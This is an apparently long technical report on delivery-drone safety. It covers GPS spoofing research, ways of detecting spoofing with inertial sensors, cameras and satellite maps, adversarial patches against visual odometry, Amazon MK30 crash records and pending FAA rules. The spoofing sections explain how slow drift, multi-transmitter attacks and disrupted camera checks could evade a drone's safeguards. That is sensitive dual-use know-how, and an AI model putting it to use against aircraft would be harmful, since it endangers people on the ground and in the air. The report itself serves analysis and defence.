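A fixed false position is enough to drive a drone away. To bring the drone to a chosen point, the attacker has to keep adjusting the signal to match the drone's real movement, which requires knowing where the drone really is.

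### The White Sands demonstration

In December 2011, Iran captured a US surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer attributed the capture to GPS spoofing. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) call the Iranian claims highly questionable because the aircraft should have been using encrypted military signals. Civilian drones lack that protection. On 19 June 2012, the University of Texas team tried to spoof a civilian drone at White Sands Missile Range at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security.

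The target was an unmodified Hornet Mini, a drone helicopter weighing about 10 lb and similar to those police forces used. It hovered about 60 ft above the ground, roughly 620 metres from the spoofer. The counterfeit signals closely matched the real ones at first, so the receiver switched to them smoothly. The spoofer then simulated a movement, and the drone moved the opposite way, descending when the false movement was upwards. According to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), a safety pilot took over just before the drone hit the ground.

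The descent is surprising because the Hornet Mini took its height from an altimeter and ignored the height that GPS reported. But its navigation filter also used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the height, which it then corrected with the altimeter. Suppose, for illustration, that the filter removes 20% of any disagreement each second, and GPS overstates the upward speed by 4 metres per second. The height estimate drifts upwards until it is 20 metres too high, when the correction cancels the false climb. The autopilot descends 20 metres to compensate, so a drone hovering at 60 ft (18 metres) would hit the ground even with a working altimeter.

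The team briefly controlled the drone in three dimensions, but did not fly it to a destination of their choosing. Shepard and colleagues explain that the spoofer breaks the autopilot's feedback loop, so a human operator has to take its place. The operator must always know the drone's true position to within metres, how its autopilot reacts and which path it is meant to follow. They concluded that making a drone crash is not difficult, but controlling it precisely is.

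They also recommended that non-recreational civilian drones over 18 lb carry navigation systems that can withstand or detect four standard spoofing attacks. The MK30 weighs 78 lb, so such a rule would cover it. Amazon does not say in its public descriptions of the aircraft how it would perform against these attacks.

### Consumer drones in a test chamber

Newer drones carry more sensors than the Hornet Mini, which could make spoofing harder. Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) therefore tested popular DJI and Autel models in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, taking into account their vision sensors and other navigation aids. They transmitted false signals to the drones in a controlled chamber, and an operator could change the false position during the attack with a keyboard or joystick. They tried both general strategies and ones designed for particular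 models.

The drones were still vulnerable, but an attacker had to adjust the signals carefully in real time to fully control their speed and direction. This fits the calculation above. A signal prepared in advance can push a drone away, but it cannot correct for a speed or direction the attacker did not expect.

In a chamber, the drone is always close to the operator and easy to watch, but an attacker outdoors would have to track an aircraft that might be hundreds of metres away and moving fast. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the drones' weaknesses than of the chances of stealing a parcel in flight.

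*Autonomous Aerial Delivery Vehicles, a Survey of Techniques* (2021) describes spoofing as even more demanding, with the attacker having to know the drone's position, guidance system and target location, as well as how the receiver processes signals internally. That is reasonable for a precise takeover, but an attacker who only wants to force the drone off its route needs to know much less.

### Slow drift and surprise manoeuvres

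Most drones have a GPS fail-safe, which compares the GPS position with the movement that the inertial sensors measure. If the reported position jumps 30 metres in a second and the accelerometers register nothing, the software can reject the GPS data. A slow drift is harder to detect. Suppose the software allows a 5-metre disagreement over ten seconds because of ordinary noise. A false position that drifts by 0.3 metres per second stays within this limit, but is wrong by 36 metres after two minutes.

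*SemperFi* describes a receiver that has the drone make a manoeuvre the attacker does not expect when it finds traces of a second set of signals but cannot determine which set is false. The inertial sensors register this movement, but a counterfeit signal prepared for the original path does not include it. The receiver then subtracts the false signals from the incoming ones and uses the weaker genuine signals that remain.

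Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues tested the receiver with simulators, real drones and recorded signals. In many cases, it could identify the false signals after a manoeuvre of less than 100 metres. It recovered the true location within 0.54 seconds, usually to within 20 metres. This could work well while the drone is cruising, but there may be no room for a long manoeuvre over a customer's yard, and an error of 20 metres could put the drone over the neighbour's house.

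### Spoofing several receivers at once

A drone can also check for counterfeit signals by comparing the positions computed by two GPS receivers of its own. Suppose both counterfeit signals in the one-dimensional example come from one transmitter in the west. Both reach a second receiver, 10 metres further east, later by the same amount. The calculation treats this shared delay as clock error, so both receivers compute the same position even though they are 10 metres apart. Genuine signals come from both sides, so one reaches the eastern receiver later and the other earlier, and the computed positions differ by the correct distance.

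GNSS-WASP, the attack by Tibaldo and colleagues, avoids this contradiction by using a separate transmitter for each satellite it imitates. At least four drones carry the transmitters, and each stays on the line between the target area and the satellite its transmitter imitates. The signals therefore arrive from roughly the right directions, and every receiver in the area computes its own false position. A group of drones would appear to be somewhere else with its formation intact. The attacker needs to know roughly where the group is, but not the position of each drone.

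The imitation is exact only at the centre of the area. Let *x* be the distance from the satellite to a receiver, *y* the distance from the satellite to the attacker's transmitter and *z* the distance from the transmitter to the receiver. The error in the apparent distance is

$$\Delta d=y+z-x$$

If the transmitter is 5 km directly above the centre, the error is about 1 metre for a receiver 100 metres from the centre and 99 metres for one 1,000 metres from it. But two receivers 10 metres apart have almost the same error, so the distance between their reported positions still looks right, even though both positions may be far from the ones the attacker intended.

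Tibaldo and colleagues confirmed this with six transmitters and commercial receivers. Because broadcasting false signals would have been unsafe and legally problematic, they connected the equipment by cable and simulated the signals' paths through the air. Up to 750 metres from the centre, the average error in a single receiver's position was at most 10.52 metres. At 1,000 metres, the measured distance between two receivers about 10 metres apart was wrong by an average of 0.97 metres, an error that ordinary GPS noise can hide.

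A second receiver on a delivery drone, or a fixed one at the depot, would not reliably expose an advanced attacker. Comparing the reported positions of several drones would not help much either if they were all in the affected area. Even a surprise manoeuvre could fail, because the computed position follows the drone's real movements. Tibaldo and colleagues found that widely spaced receivers can still detect the attack by collecting small errors over time, but this takes more equipment and delays the alarm.

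However, the attack would be difficult to carry out. The attacker has to keep at least four flying transmitters in position and synchronised to within nanoseconds, which the cable tests did not demonstrate. The simulations covered one square kilometre, and an MK30 at cruising speed crosses a kilometre in about 33 seconds. The attacker would have to move the covered area along with the drone, or choose a place such as a depot, where many flights start and end.

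### Comparing GPS with the movement in the images

A camera does not depend on radio signals, so a drone can use it to check its GPS position. *VISAS* (Davidovich, Nassi and Elovici, 2022) proposes a way to do this without extra hardware or a map. The software saves one image a second with its GPS position and measures how similar each new image is to the first. The similarity falls as the drone moves away. The software fits a straight line to the first few measurements, uses it to predict the distance at the next image, and raises an alarm if GPS reports a very different distance.

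In a simulated flight 50 metres above Manhattan, the similarity *s*, in percent, at a distance of *X* metres was approximately

$$s=100.8-1.07X$$

If the next image is 80% similar to the first, the drone should have moved about 19 metres. A GPS distance of 30 metres would then be suspicious.

In the real-world test, Davidovich and colleagues flew a DJI Mavic 2 Pro over two urban areas at about 4 km/h and collected around 2,700 images at each of two heights, 50 and 100 metres. They claim the method can detect any attack that moves the reported position by 1 to 4 metres, but the evidence is weak. The flights tested how well the line predicted the GPS distances, and the paper describes no counterfeit signals. The largest prediction errors were 6 metres at the lower height and 5 metres at the upper one, so an alarm set to go off at 1 metre would also go off during normal flight. An alarm set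 above 6 metres would be more realistic and would still detect a large, sudden diversion.

At delivery speeds, a drone taking one image a second would also leave the first scene before the software could make a prediction. According to the formula, the similarity reaches zero after about 94 metres, which an MK30 covers in roughly three seconds, but the best results at 50 metres came from fitting the line to four or five images. Taking more images per second should solve this.

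Terrain and light affect the error more. In the simulation, the average error was about 16 times as large over the lake in Central Park as over Manhattan at the same height and speed, because the water had few details to compare. Reducing the light from 25% to 10% of normal raised the error about tenfold at a height of 50 metres.

The method also checks only distance. If the drone flies 20 metres north and GPS reports 20 metres east, the distances agree and the software raises no alarm. It would not detect a constant exaggeration of the drone's speed either. If GPS reported 6 metres per second instead of 5 from the first image onwards, the software would fit its line to the false distances, and the next false distance would match the prediction. After a minute, the reported position would be wrong by 60 metres.

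Visual odometry, which estimates movement from successive images, can detect both errors because it measures direction as well as distance and does not have to learn the scale from GPS. But with the 1% drift assumed earlier, a drone flying at 30 metres per second accumulates up to 0.3 metres of uncertainty each second. A false position that drifts more slowly than that can go undetected for the whole flight.

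### Comparing the image with a satellite map

A satellite map gives the drone an absolute reference, so errors do not accumulate. *DeepSIM* (Xue, Niu and colleagues, 2020) used neural networks to compare the drone's current image with a stored satellite image of its reported GPS position. If the two show different places, the GPS position is probably false. The researchers trained and tested the networks on 967 image pairs, some from real drones. The best network detected spoofing with a success rate of about 95%, in less than 100 milliseconds.

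That rate would be too low for a drone that acted on every result. If the network also rejected 5% of genuine positions, a check every second would produce about 30 false alarms in a ten-minute flight. The software could wait for several rejections in a row, but consecutive images look alike, so the network's mistakes are also likely to come in runs.

Davidovich and colleagues object that map matching requires preparation and a large database. This is less of an obstacle for a delivery company with a fixed service area. At 25 centimetres per pixel, the 175 square miles around an Amazon launch site come to about 7 billion pixels, or 22 gigabytes of uncompressed colour images. A drone that flies a predefined route needs only the part of the map along it. Keeping the map current is harder, since snow, new buildings or felled trees can make a correct GPS position look false.

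Newer methods calculate where the drone is, instead of only accepting or rejecting the GPS position. One approach divides the satellite map into square tiles and finds the tile that best matches the camera image, but the result is then only as precise as the tiles are small. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Matching to Tiles*, compare the image with four neighbouring tiles at once. The network weights the coordinates of each tile, *c*ⱼ, by its similarity to the image, *α*ⱼ, to get a first estimate:

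$$q=\sum_{j=1}^{4}\alpha_j c_j$$

The tiles are 64 metres wide. If the two eastern tiles together get 80% of the weight, the estimate lies 19 metres east of the point where the four tiles meet, instead of at the centre of a tile. Further layers refine this position and estimate the drone's heading.

Liu and colleagues report lower errors than earlier matching methods, but their drone views came from Google Earth's three-dimensional model of four cities, not from a camera in flight. In their navigation tests, the software chose each new set of map tiles from the drone's last estimated position. A large error in that estimate could therefore make it search the wrong part of the map, and so would a false GPS position if the software used it to choose tiles.

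A slanted camera view is hard to match with a satellite image because it shows walls, while the satellite image shows mainly roofs. *Unifying UAV Cross-View Geo-Localization via 3D Geometric Perception* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses several drone images to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions, then generates an overhead view to compare with the map. It reports errors on the order of metres on two public image collections. If a delivery drone achieved this accuracy in flight, comparing its view with the map would reveal a diversion of 20 or 30 metres, however slowly the false position had drifted.

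This is the main advantage of a map over the other checks:

| Check | Sudden jump | Slow drift | Constant offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors | Detectable | Only above the software's tolerance | Not detectable |
| Movement in the images | Detectable | Only if faster than the visual estimate's own drift | Not detectable |
| Satellite map | Detectable | Detectable once larger than the matching error | Detectable if larger than the matching error |

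A constant offset could arise if a drone switched on its receiver where someone was already spoofing GPS. The reported position would be wrong from the start but would then change correctly with each movement. A simple precaution is for the operator to compare the first GPS position with the launch pad's exact coordinates, which are already known.

### If the attacker also targets the camera

Davidovich and colleagues assume that nobody can falsify the drone's video. This assumption is unsafe, because Davidson and colleagues had already used projected light in 2016 to make a hovering drone's camera register movement that was not there. *Autonomous Aerial Delivery Vehicles, a Survey of Techniques* cites the 2016 work as evidence that visual odometry has flaws, especially over ground with few features. Comparing similar images also works badly over such ground, so the camera check would be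 weak there and relatively easy to disturb.

Printed patterns can also disturb visual odometry. In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022) placed computed patches in simulated drone navigation scenes and significantly increased the error of a neural network that estimates camera movement. They found a comparable weakness with real images. The camera check can therefore fail, although increasing the error is easier than producing a specific error.

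To hide GPS spoofing completely, the attacker would have to make the camera register the same false movement as the GPS receiver. Suppose the false position drifts east at 1 metre per second while the drone is 50 metres up. In the illustrative camera's image, the ground would have to shift by an extra 20 pixels a second, steadily and in the right direction. A patch that only confused the network would probably produce a different movement, and the disagreement with GPS could set off the alarm.

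A cruder attack might still succeed by making the camera's estimate so unreliable that the software stops relying on it. The navigation filter in the earlier example gives GPS 80% of the weight. If visual interference raised the typical error of the inertial and visual estimate from 4 to 10 metres and the filter accounted for this, the weight of GPS would rise to 96%. A false GPS position would then have more influence, even though the camera did not agree with it.

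A patch or light that disturbs only the camera could also make it disagree with a genuine GPS signal, causing the software to report spoofing when there is none. If the drone then stopped using GPS, it would depend on the camera that the attacker had disturbed. A safer design would check a third source, such as lidar or a satellite map, before rejecting GPS or the camera.

An attacker can control more of the image when the drone is lower. At the MK30's typical outbound height of 200 ft, a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image from the illustrative camera covers about 7,700 square metres of ground, and a sheet the size of the car-roof patch would fill about 0.01% of it. At the drop height of 13 ft, the same sheet would fill about 3%. Map matching is also less useful at the drop height, because the view is less than 8 metres wide, or about 31 pixels of a satellite image with 25-centimetre pixels. The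 camera is therefore likely to be a better check on GPS in cruise than in the last metres of the descent.

The simulation by Khazraei and colleagues comes closest to a combined attack, but its attacker replaced the data inside the drone instead of misleading its sensors from outside. None of the experiments described here combined a radio spoofer with a printed pattern or projected light against the same aircraft. Separate tests of the radio and visual methods suggest that together they could defeat a camera check, but coordinating them against a moving drone would be harder than using either alone.

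## Amazon's MK30 crashes: perception and obstacle failures without a known attacker

No published report attributes any crash of Amazon's MK30 to an attack. The crashes still show what happens when a working delivery drone misses an obstacle or misreads a sensor, which are the errors an attacker would try to cause.

The FAA regulates delivery drone flights, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and determines their probable cause.

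| Date | Place | Event | Official cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2024 | Pendleton, Oregon (test range) | Two drones shut off their propellers in the air | Wrong altitude indication after a software update |
| 21 February 2025 | Pendleton, Oregon (test range) | One drone avoided an aircraft above it and hit a cart | Failure to stay clear of an obstacle |
| 1 October 2025 | Tolleson, Arizona | Two drones hit the same crane | None published |
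| 18 November 2025 | Waco, Texas | One drone hit an internet cable | None published |
| February 2026 | Richardson, Texas | One drone hit an apartment building | None published |
| 20 November 2026 | Huntington Woods, Michigan | One drone hit a cable and came down on a garage | None published |

Only the accidents on Amazon's test range have an official cause. For the four accidents in places where people live and work, the public has witness accounts, company statements and, in Tolleson, flight data.

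### Two drones and one crane

The Tolleson collisions are the best documented of the four. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that copies the agency's records, gives the details of the first flight, and a separate record on NTSB Reports (2025) covers the second. Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a job site 1.25 miles from Amazon's depot |
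| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:47 | The first drone leaves the depot |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves the depot |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

The planned route was about 200 ft above the ground. The crane operator estimated that the crane was about 197 ft tall, so the drones would have cleared it by only about 3 ft even if they had held their altitude perfectly. He estimated that they struck the boom at 150 to 165 ft.

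This estimate is hard to reconcile with the first drone's data, which end at an altitude of about 200 ft, some 150 ft west of the crane. At the MK30's typical cruising speed, the drone would have hit the crane about a second and a half later. Even with no lift, it would have fallen only about 37 ft in that time. The operator's estimate may be too low, the recorded altitude may be slightly too high, or the drone may have started a steep descent just before it hit the boom.

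The second drone dropped from about 200 to 60 ft within four seconds, and its data end about 160 ft beyond the crane. FLYING notes that it is unclear whether the descent began before the impact. A falling object takes three seconds to drop 140 ft, so the drone most likely hit the crane and then fell. If the descent was instead an attempt to avoid the crane, it began too late.

It was daylight, with calm wind, no cloud ceiling and 10 miles of visibility, so the weather does not explain why neither drone avoided the crane.

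Both batteries came out of the aircraft and caught fire on the ground. The crane had paint marks but no structural damage. The NTSB records list no injuries, although Gizmodo's *Amazon Delivery Drones Crash Into a Crane in Arizona, Feds Investigating* cites a CNBC report that one person was examined for smoke inhalation. The flight data contradict another secondhand report in the Gizmodo article, that the drones were returning to the warehouse. The first drone reached the crane less than two minutes after leaving the depot, and at the MK30's typical return height of 345 ft, it would have passed almost 150 ft above the boom.

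### Whether Amazon's technology was at fault

Amazon finished an internal review within a day. A spokesperson said the company was confident that "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them" (Niles, *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*). Amazon added more visual inspections for obstructions such as cranes. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reported that deliveries would restart that Friday, two days after the collisions.

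The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, disagreed, arguing that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes seemed to indicate "a systemic problem". It was responding to a proposed rule that would require some of its members to give way to drones, so AOPA, like Amazon, had an interest in the outcome.

The two collisions are weaker evidence of a general fault than they appear, because the drones flew the same route past the same crane in the same weather. Whatever caused the first collision probably affected the second drone too. But Amazon's statement is not very reassuring either. If Amazon designed the MK30 to detect a crane during cruise, two drones failed to detect it or respond to it in clear weather. If it did not, the drones may have worked as designed, but their safety depended on two rooftop scans a day. AOPA's word "systemic" fits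 both explanations.

The second launch is a separate problem, because the drone left the depot more than seven minutes after the first drone's data had stopped and flew towards the same crane. The NTSB records do not make clear whether Amazon's staff knew by then that they had lost a drone. A rule that closed a route whenever a drone on it stopped reporting its position would have prevented the second collision, even if nobody yet knew about the crane.

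Extra inspections reduce the risk, and a scan at nine o'clock would have found this crane. But workers put it up in half an hour or less, so another crane could go up just after a scan and stand in the route undetected until the next one. Only detection in flight or immediate reports from building sites would reveal it sooner.

The available records show no final NTSB finding on Tolleson. Both copies have the status "factual report" and give no probable cause. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that the agency classified the investigation as Class 3, a category meant to identify the safety issues behind an accident. The important open question is whether the cameras failed to detect the crane, or detected it but the planner did not change the route in time.

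### Propellers that stopped in the air

In the Pendleton crashes of December 2024, two drones misread their height. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a republished Bloomberg investigation, reports that the first drone dropped a package at a dummy house and returned to its landing pad, then cut power to all six propellers about 217 ft above the ground and fell. A second drone did the same four minutes later at 183 ft.

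According to NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed, false lidar readings caused the software to register the drones as landed and switch off their motors. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, an unofficial copy of the NTSB record for one of the crashes, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power.

The wrong altitude indication and the software update are well supported, but the role of rain is disputed. Bloomberg wrote that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made their lidar sensors more prone to error in it. But FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, and the probable cause in RecallCheck's copy does not mention any. A weather station can miss a light local shower, which might explain the difference.

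The older MK27 had a safeguard against this error. Besides lidar, it had two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that the ground pushed in when the drone landed. One of Bloomberg's sources said the software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. If the lidar falsely indicated a landing at 217 ft, both switches would still be extended, and the propellers would keep turning.

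Such a vote helps a lot if the sensors fail independently. If each sensor falsely indicates a landing once in 10,000 flights, at least two of the three would do so together in only about three flights in 100 million. Three lidars of the same type would not give this protection, because rain, dust or a software fault could affect all of them at once. The switches helped because they detected contact with the ground instead of measuring distance.

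Amazon had removed the switches from the MK30. Three people familiar with the aircraft told Bloomberg that such a backup sensor might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and the assumption "irresponsible". It said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors. Amazon's later decision to combine several sensor inputs suggests that the drone had relied too heavily on lidar, but it does not prove that the switches would have prevented the two crashes.

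In January 2025, Amazon paused its commercial drone deliveries. Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents* quotes the company saying the crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause. Amazon later said that dust in Arizona could also interfere with the altitude sensors in very rare cases. The FAA approved changes to the altitude system on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April. The dust problem matters because it came from the delivery area, whereas the December crashes happened during a test of new software.

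Both drones failed within minutes of each other because they ran the same software. The Pendleton crashes show that one false reading was enough to bring down each aircraft, but not that an outsider could cause such a reading.

### Avoiding one obstacle and hitting another

Two months later, another MK30 crashed at Pendleton during a test of its response to obstacles. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), Amazon wanted to test the contingency landing during the vertical climb after a delivery. So its staff put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew a small commercial drone above the hovering MK30.

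The MK30 detected the drone overhead and descended to avoid it. On the way down it hit the cart, then came to rest on the ground nearby. It then took off again unintentionally, swung back and forth, and fell. Amazon reported no mechanical failure before the accident. The NTSB said the probable cause was the aircraft's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control.

This is the clearest public example of how avoiding one obstacle can bring a drone closer to another. The obstacle overhead was real, but the MK30 would presumably respond the same way to a false one detected with equal confidence.

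The NTSB report does not establish whether the perception system missed the cart or the planner gave priority to avoiding the drone above. Better detection would help in the first case. In the second, the planner would need to compare the space above, below and to each side before moving. The unplanned take-off is also unexplained, and arguably more worrying, because a recovery team or customer could be standing next to a drone that appears to have landed.

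Amazon's engineers had set up both obstacles to make the test difficult, so the crash does not show how often the MK30 would fail in an ordinary yard. FLYING mentions another September 2024 accident at Pendleton, in which two MK30s collided while Amazon was testing the loss of an engine.

### Cables above two back yards

On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco hit a thin internet cable while climbing after a delivery. According to The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*, video reviewed by CNBC shows one of the six propellers caught in the line. The motors then shut down and the drone made a controlled descent. Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* describes a slow descent. Some of the motors probably ran for part of the way down, since the drone would have dropped quickly with all six stopped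 unless the cable was holding it up.

Amazon reported the incident to the FAA, paid for the cable repair and said, "This was not a crash." It called the descent a "safe contingent landing". The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB did not, because it classified the incident as a "non-action event". Amazon's description is reasonable for what happened after the impact, since the drone landed and nobody was hurt, but it does not explain why the drone hit the cable.

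A year later, a similar accident in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, ended worse. After delivering a bottle of shampoo to a back yard, the drone was climbing away when it hit a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller. Mint, citing local television, reports that the customer realised the drone was under a wire and about to rise into it. Video shows it wobbling out of control before it came down on the neighbour's garage, causing minor damage. The FAA's preliminary report says it became entangled in power lines.

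Amazon said that the drone "landed on a resident's garage" and that nobody was injured. "Landed" understates what happened, because the drone had lost a propeller and got caught in power lines. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reported that federal regulators had opened an investigation. The NTSB's position is less clear. Michigan Public's *After drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop, federal regulators are gathering information* (2026) quoted the agency as still undecided on 23 November, while Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* lists it as investigating alongside the FAA.

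In both accidents, the drone descended to its drop height without hitting the cable, then hit it on the way up. If it had climbed along exactly the same path, it should have missed the cable again. Wind or a small sideways correction before the drop may have moved the drone under the cable. The cable may also have swung, or the drone may have descended so close to it that a slightly different path up was enough to hit it.

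The drone had little time to react. A cable 20 ft above the ground is 7 ft above a drone at its drop height, and at the average climb speed in Amazon's flight profile, the drone covers that distance in just over a second. At that range, an upward-facing camera like the illustrative one used earlier would record a cable 1 centimetre thick as a line about 5 pixels wide, which is enough to detect in principle. The February test shows that the MK30 can detect at least some objects overhead, but a drone is much easier to recognise than a cable.

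Stereo matching is already difficult on thin wires, and it is especially unreliable when a cable runs parallel to the line between the two cameras, because every point along the cable looks like the next. Cameras placed at different angles would help, as would a network trained to find wires.

Amazon's check of each address before the first delivery should also help, but it is likely to miss some cables if it relies on satellite images. At 25 centimetres per pixel, a 1-centimetre cable is one twenty-fifth of a pixel wide. It is not known whether Amazon's checks missed the cables in Waco and Huntington Woods or the company accepted drop points near cables it knew about. Any changes Amazon made after Waco did not prevent the second accident.

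### The apartment building in Richardson

Even less is known about the crash in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026. A resident filming the drone said it moved slowly towards her apartment building before fragments fell and the drone crashed below (Ryan, *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*). Smoke rose from the wreckage, but the fire department found no fire and only minimal damage to the building. Amazon apologised, arranged repairs and said it was investigating the cause.

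A building is much larger than a cable and easier to detect, so it seems less likely that the drone failed to recognise it. The slow approach suggests that the drone was flying on its vertical propellers rather than cruising past. It may have had a false position, drifted in the wind, suffered a mechanical fault or misjudged its distance to the wall. A witness's impression of speed is not enough to tell which of these happened, and there seems to be no published finding that settles it.

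### How rare "extremely rare" is

After the Huntington Woods crash, Amazon called such incidents "extremely rare" and said its drones had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026 and were flying nearly 6,000 a day. Crashes may well be extremely rare per delivery, but their total also depends on the number of flights. If one delivery in 200,000 ended in a crash, a drone would crash about every 33 days at the current delivery volume. At Amazon's target of 500 million deliveries a year by 2030, the same crash rate would mean 2,500 crashes a year.

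The true incident rate is uncertain because public accounts do not include a full count. The Waco incident became widely known through a customer's video, and the Richardson incident was also filmed. News coverage may omit minor contacts with branches or cables that nobody filmed, although Amazon may have reported them to the FAA.

### The rules that apply now

The drones in Tolleson were flying under Part 135 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers commercial operators that carry passengers or cargo on demand. These rules were written for aircraft with pilots on board, so Amazon also needed an exemption, number 18601E. The FAA sets further conditions in a company's operations specifications. The FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025) covers a proposed change to these conditions that would let Amazon use the MK30 for testing and training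 at Pendleton.

The Pendleton accidents of December 2024 and February 2025 happened on flights under Part 91, the general rules for flying, and the February aircraft had an experimental certificate. A test flight may therefore involve software or manoeuvres that Amazon would not use over a customer's house, which is another reason not to calculate delivery risk from the test crashes.

### What Part 108 would change

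On 7 August 2025, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration published proposed rules, called Part 108, meant to make drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight routine. According to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026), the rules would replace individual waivers with a common approval system based on risk. A related Part 146 would regulate companies that provide supporting services to drone operators.

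Part 108 was still not final on 3 December 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the law gave the FAA until 7 December to issue the rule, but the White House office that reviews federal regulations had held the text since 10 July. DLA Piper (2025), in *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, calculated that an executive order had set an earlier deadline in April. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, pointed out that the contents of the final version were not public when the FAA submitted it for review. The proposal is therefore only a guide to what the final rule may require.

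The FAA's proposal would require operators to have cybersecurity policies and procedures, and certain staff would have to pass a security check. DLA Piper's summary describes these as general duties. They should help against attackers who break into a drone's software, alter its training data or intercept its video link. But good computer security would not stop a printed pattern, a bright light or a counterfeit GPS signal. Whether the final rule covers these depends on how broadly the FAA defines cybersecurity and whether it requires sensor tests.

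Most of the public debate about obstacles has been about other aircraft. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to drones. Ryan lists exceptions near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026, and CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* lists the topics as right of way, ADS-B and the systems that detect and avoid other aircraft. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between crewed aircraft and drones.

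None of this would have helped in Tolleson, Waco or Huntington Woods, because cranes and cables do not broadcast their position. The proposal's preflight checks and its approval of the area where a company flies are more relevant, and Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* describes both. To be useful, a check before the second Tolleson flight would have had to take into account the loss of the first drone seven minutes earlier. A check from the depot is of little use against cables that nobody has mapped, so the drone has to detect those itself. It is not yet clear whether the final rule will require this, or how well a drone would have to do it.

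## What false obstacles, missed obstacles and false positions do to a delivery flight

Accident reports describe how a flight ended, but rarely how much one wrong reading contributed. A simple calculation can help separate the effects. Suppose an MK30 flies straight to a customer 7.5 miles (12.07 km) away, the longest distance in the FAA assessment, at its top cruising speed of 73 mph (32.6 metres per second). The outbound leg takes about 370 seconds. All figures for this flight are illustrative. Amazon has not published how the MK30's planner works, so this example assumes the kind of planner that research drones use.

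### How a planner stores obstacles and chooses a path

Many planners map the space around the drone as small cubes, each marked as free, occupied or unknown. A second map gives the distance from each free cube to the nearest obstacle. The research drone in *Teach-Repeat-Replan* (2019) used both maps.

The planner then enlarges every obstacle by a safety radius to allow for the drone's size and small errors. A larger radius is safer but can close a usable gap. In simulated flights through a dense forest, the planner in *Computationally Efficient Obstacle Avoidance Trajectory Planner for UAVs* (2020) sometimes found no path between pillars that were far enough apart for the drone to pass. A false obstacle can also close a usable gap. With a safety radius of 5 metres, the planner needs a gap at least 10 metres wide, so a 20-metre gap is open. A false obstacle 2 metres wide in the middle leaves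 only 9 metres on either side, so the planner treats the whole gap as closed.

When several paths are free, the planner picks the one with the fewest penalty points. Suppose it adds 1 point per metre, plus 5 points for each metre flown close to an obstacle. A direct path of 200 metres with 10 metres close to an obstacle gets 250 points and a 230-metre detour gets 230, so the planner takes the detour. If the designers double the distance penalty to 2 points per metre to save energy, the direct path gets 450 points and the detour 460. The planner now takes the path near the obstacle, which leaves less room for a perception error. *Power Line Inspection Tasks with Multi-Aerial Robot Systems* (2023) found in simulation that including energy in the planner's calculation moved the drones' paths closer to the obstacles.

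The planner also has to react to new data. The system in *Flying through cluttered and dynamic environments with LiDAR* (2025) checks its planned path against each new lidar scan and the predicted positions of moving objects. If the drone would hit something on that path, the system searches for a new one.

Replanning can itself cause a crash if the path changes too abruptly. *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (2025) describes this in real flights through a forest. Each search looked for the shortest path without considering the previous one, and the drone could not always follow the new path closely. It sometimes entered the safety zone around a tree without touching the tree. The control software then could not find a valid solution, because its calculation had to start inside what it treated as an obstacle, and prolonged failures led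 to collisions. No attacker was involved, but a false obstacle that kept appearing and disappearing could cause the same instability. Clouds of leaves thrown up around the drone also caused collisions in these flights, and a delivery drone descending over a garden in autumn could face the same hazard.

### When the drone hovers, turns back or lands

If the planner finds no path, the drone can wait, turn back or make a contingency landing. Waiting makes sense if the obstacle may move, but a winged drone like the MK30 first has to brake and switch to vertical flight. The drone can turn back if its battery has enough energy for the return and the landing. If it doesn't, or if the return path is also blocked, the drone has to land where it is.

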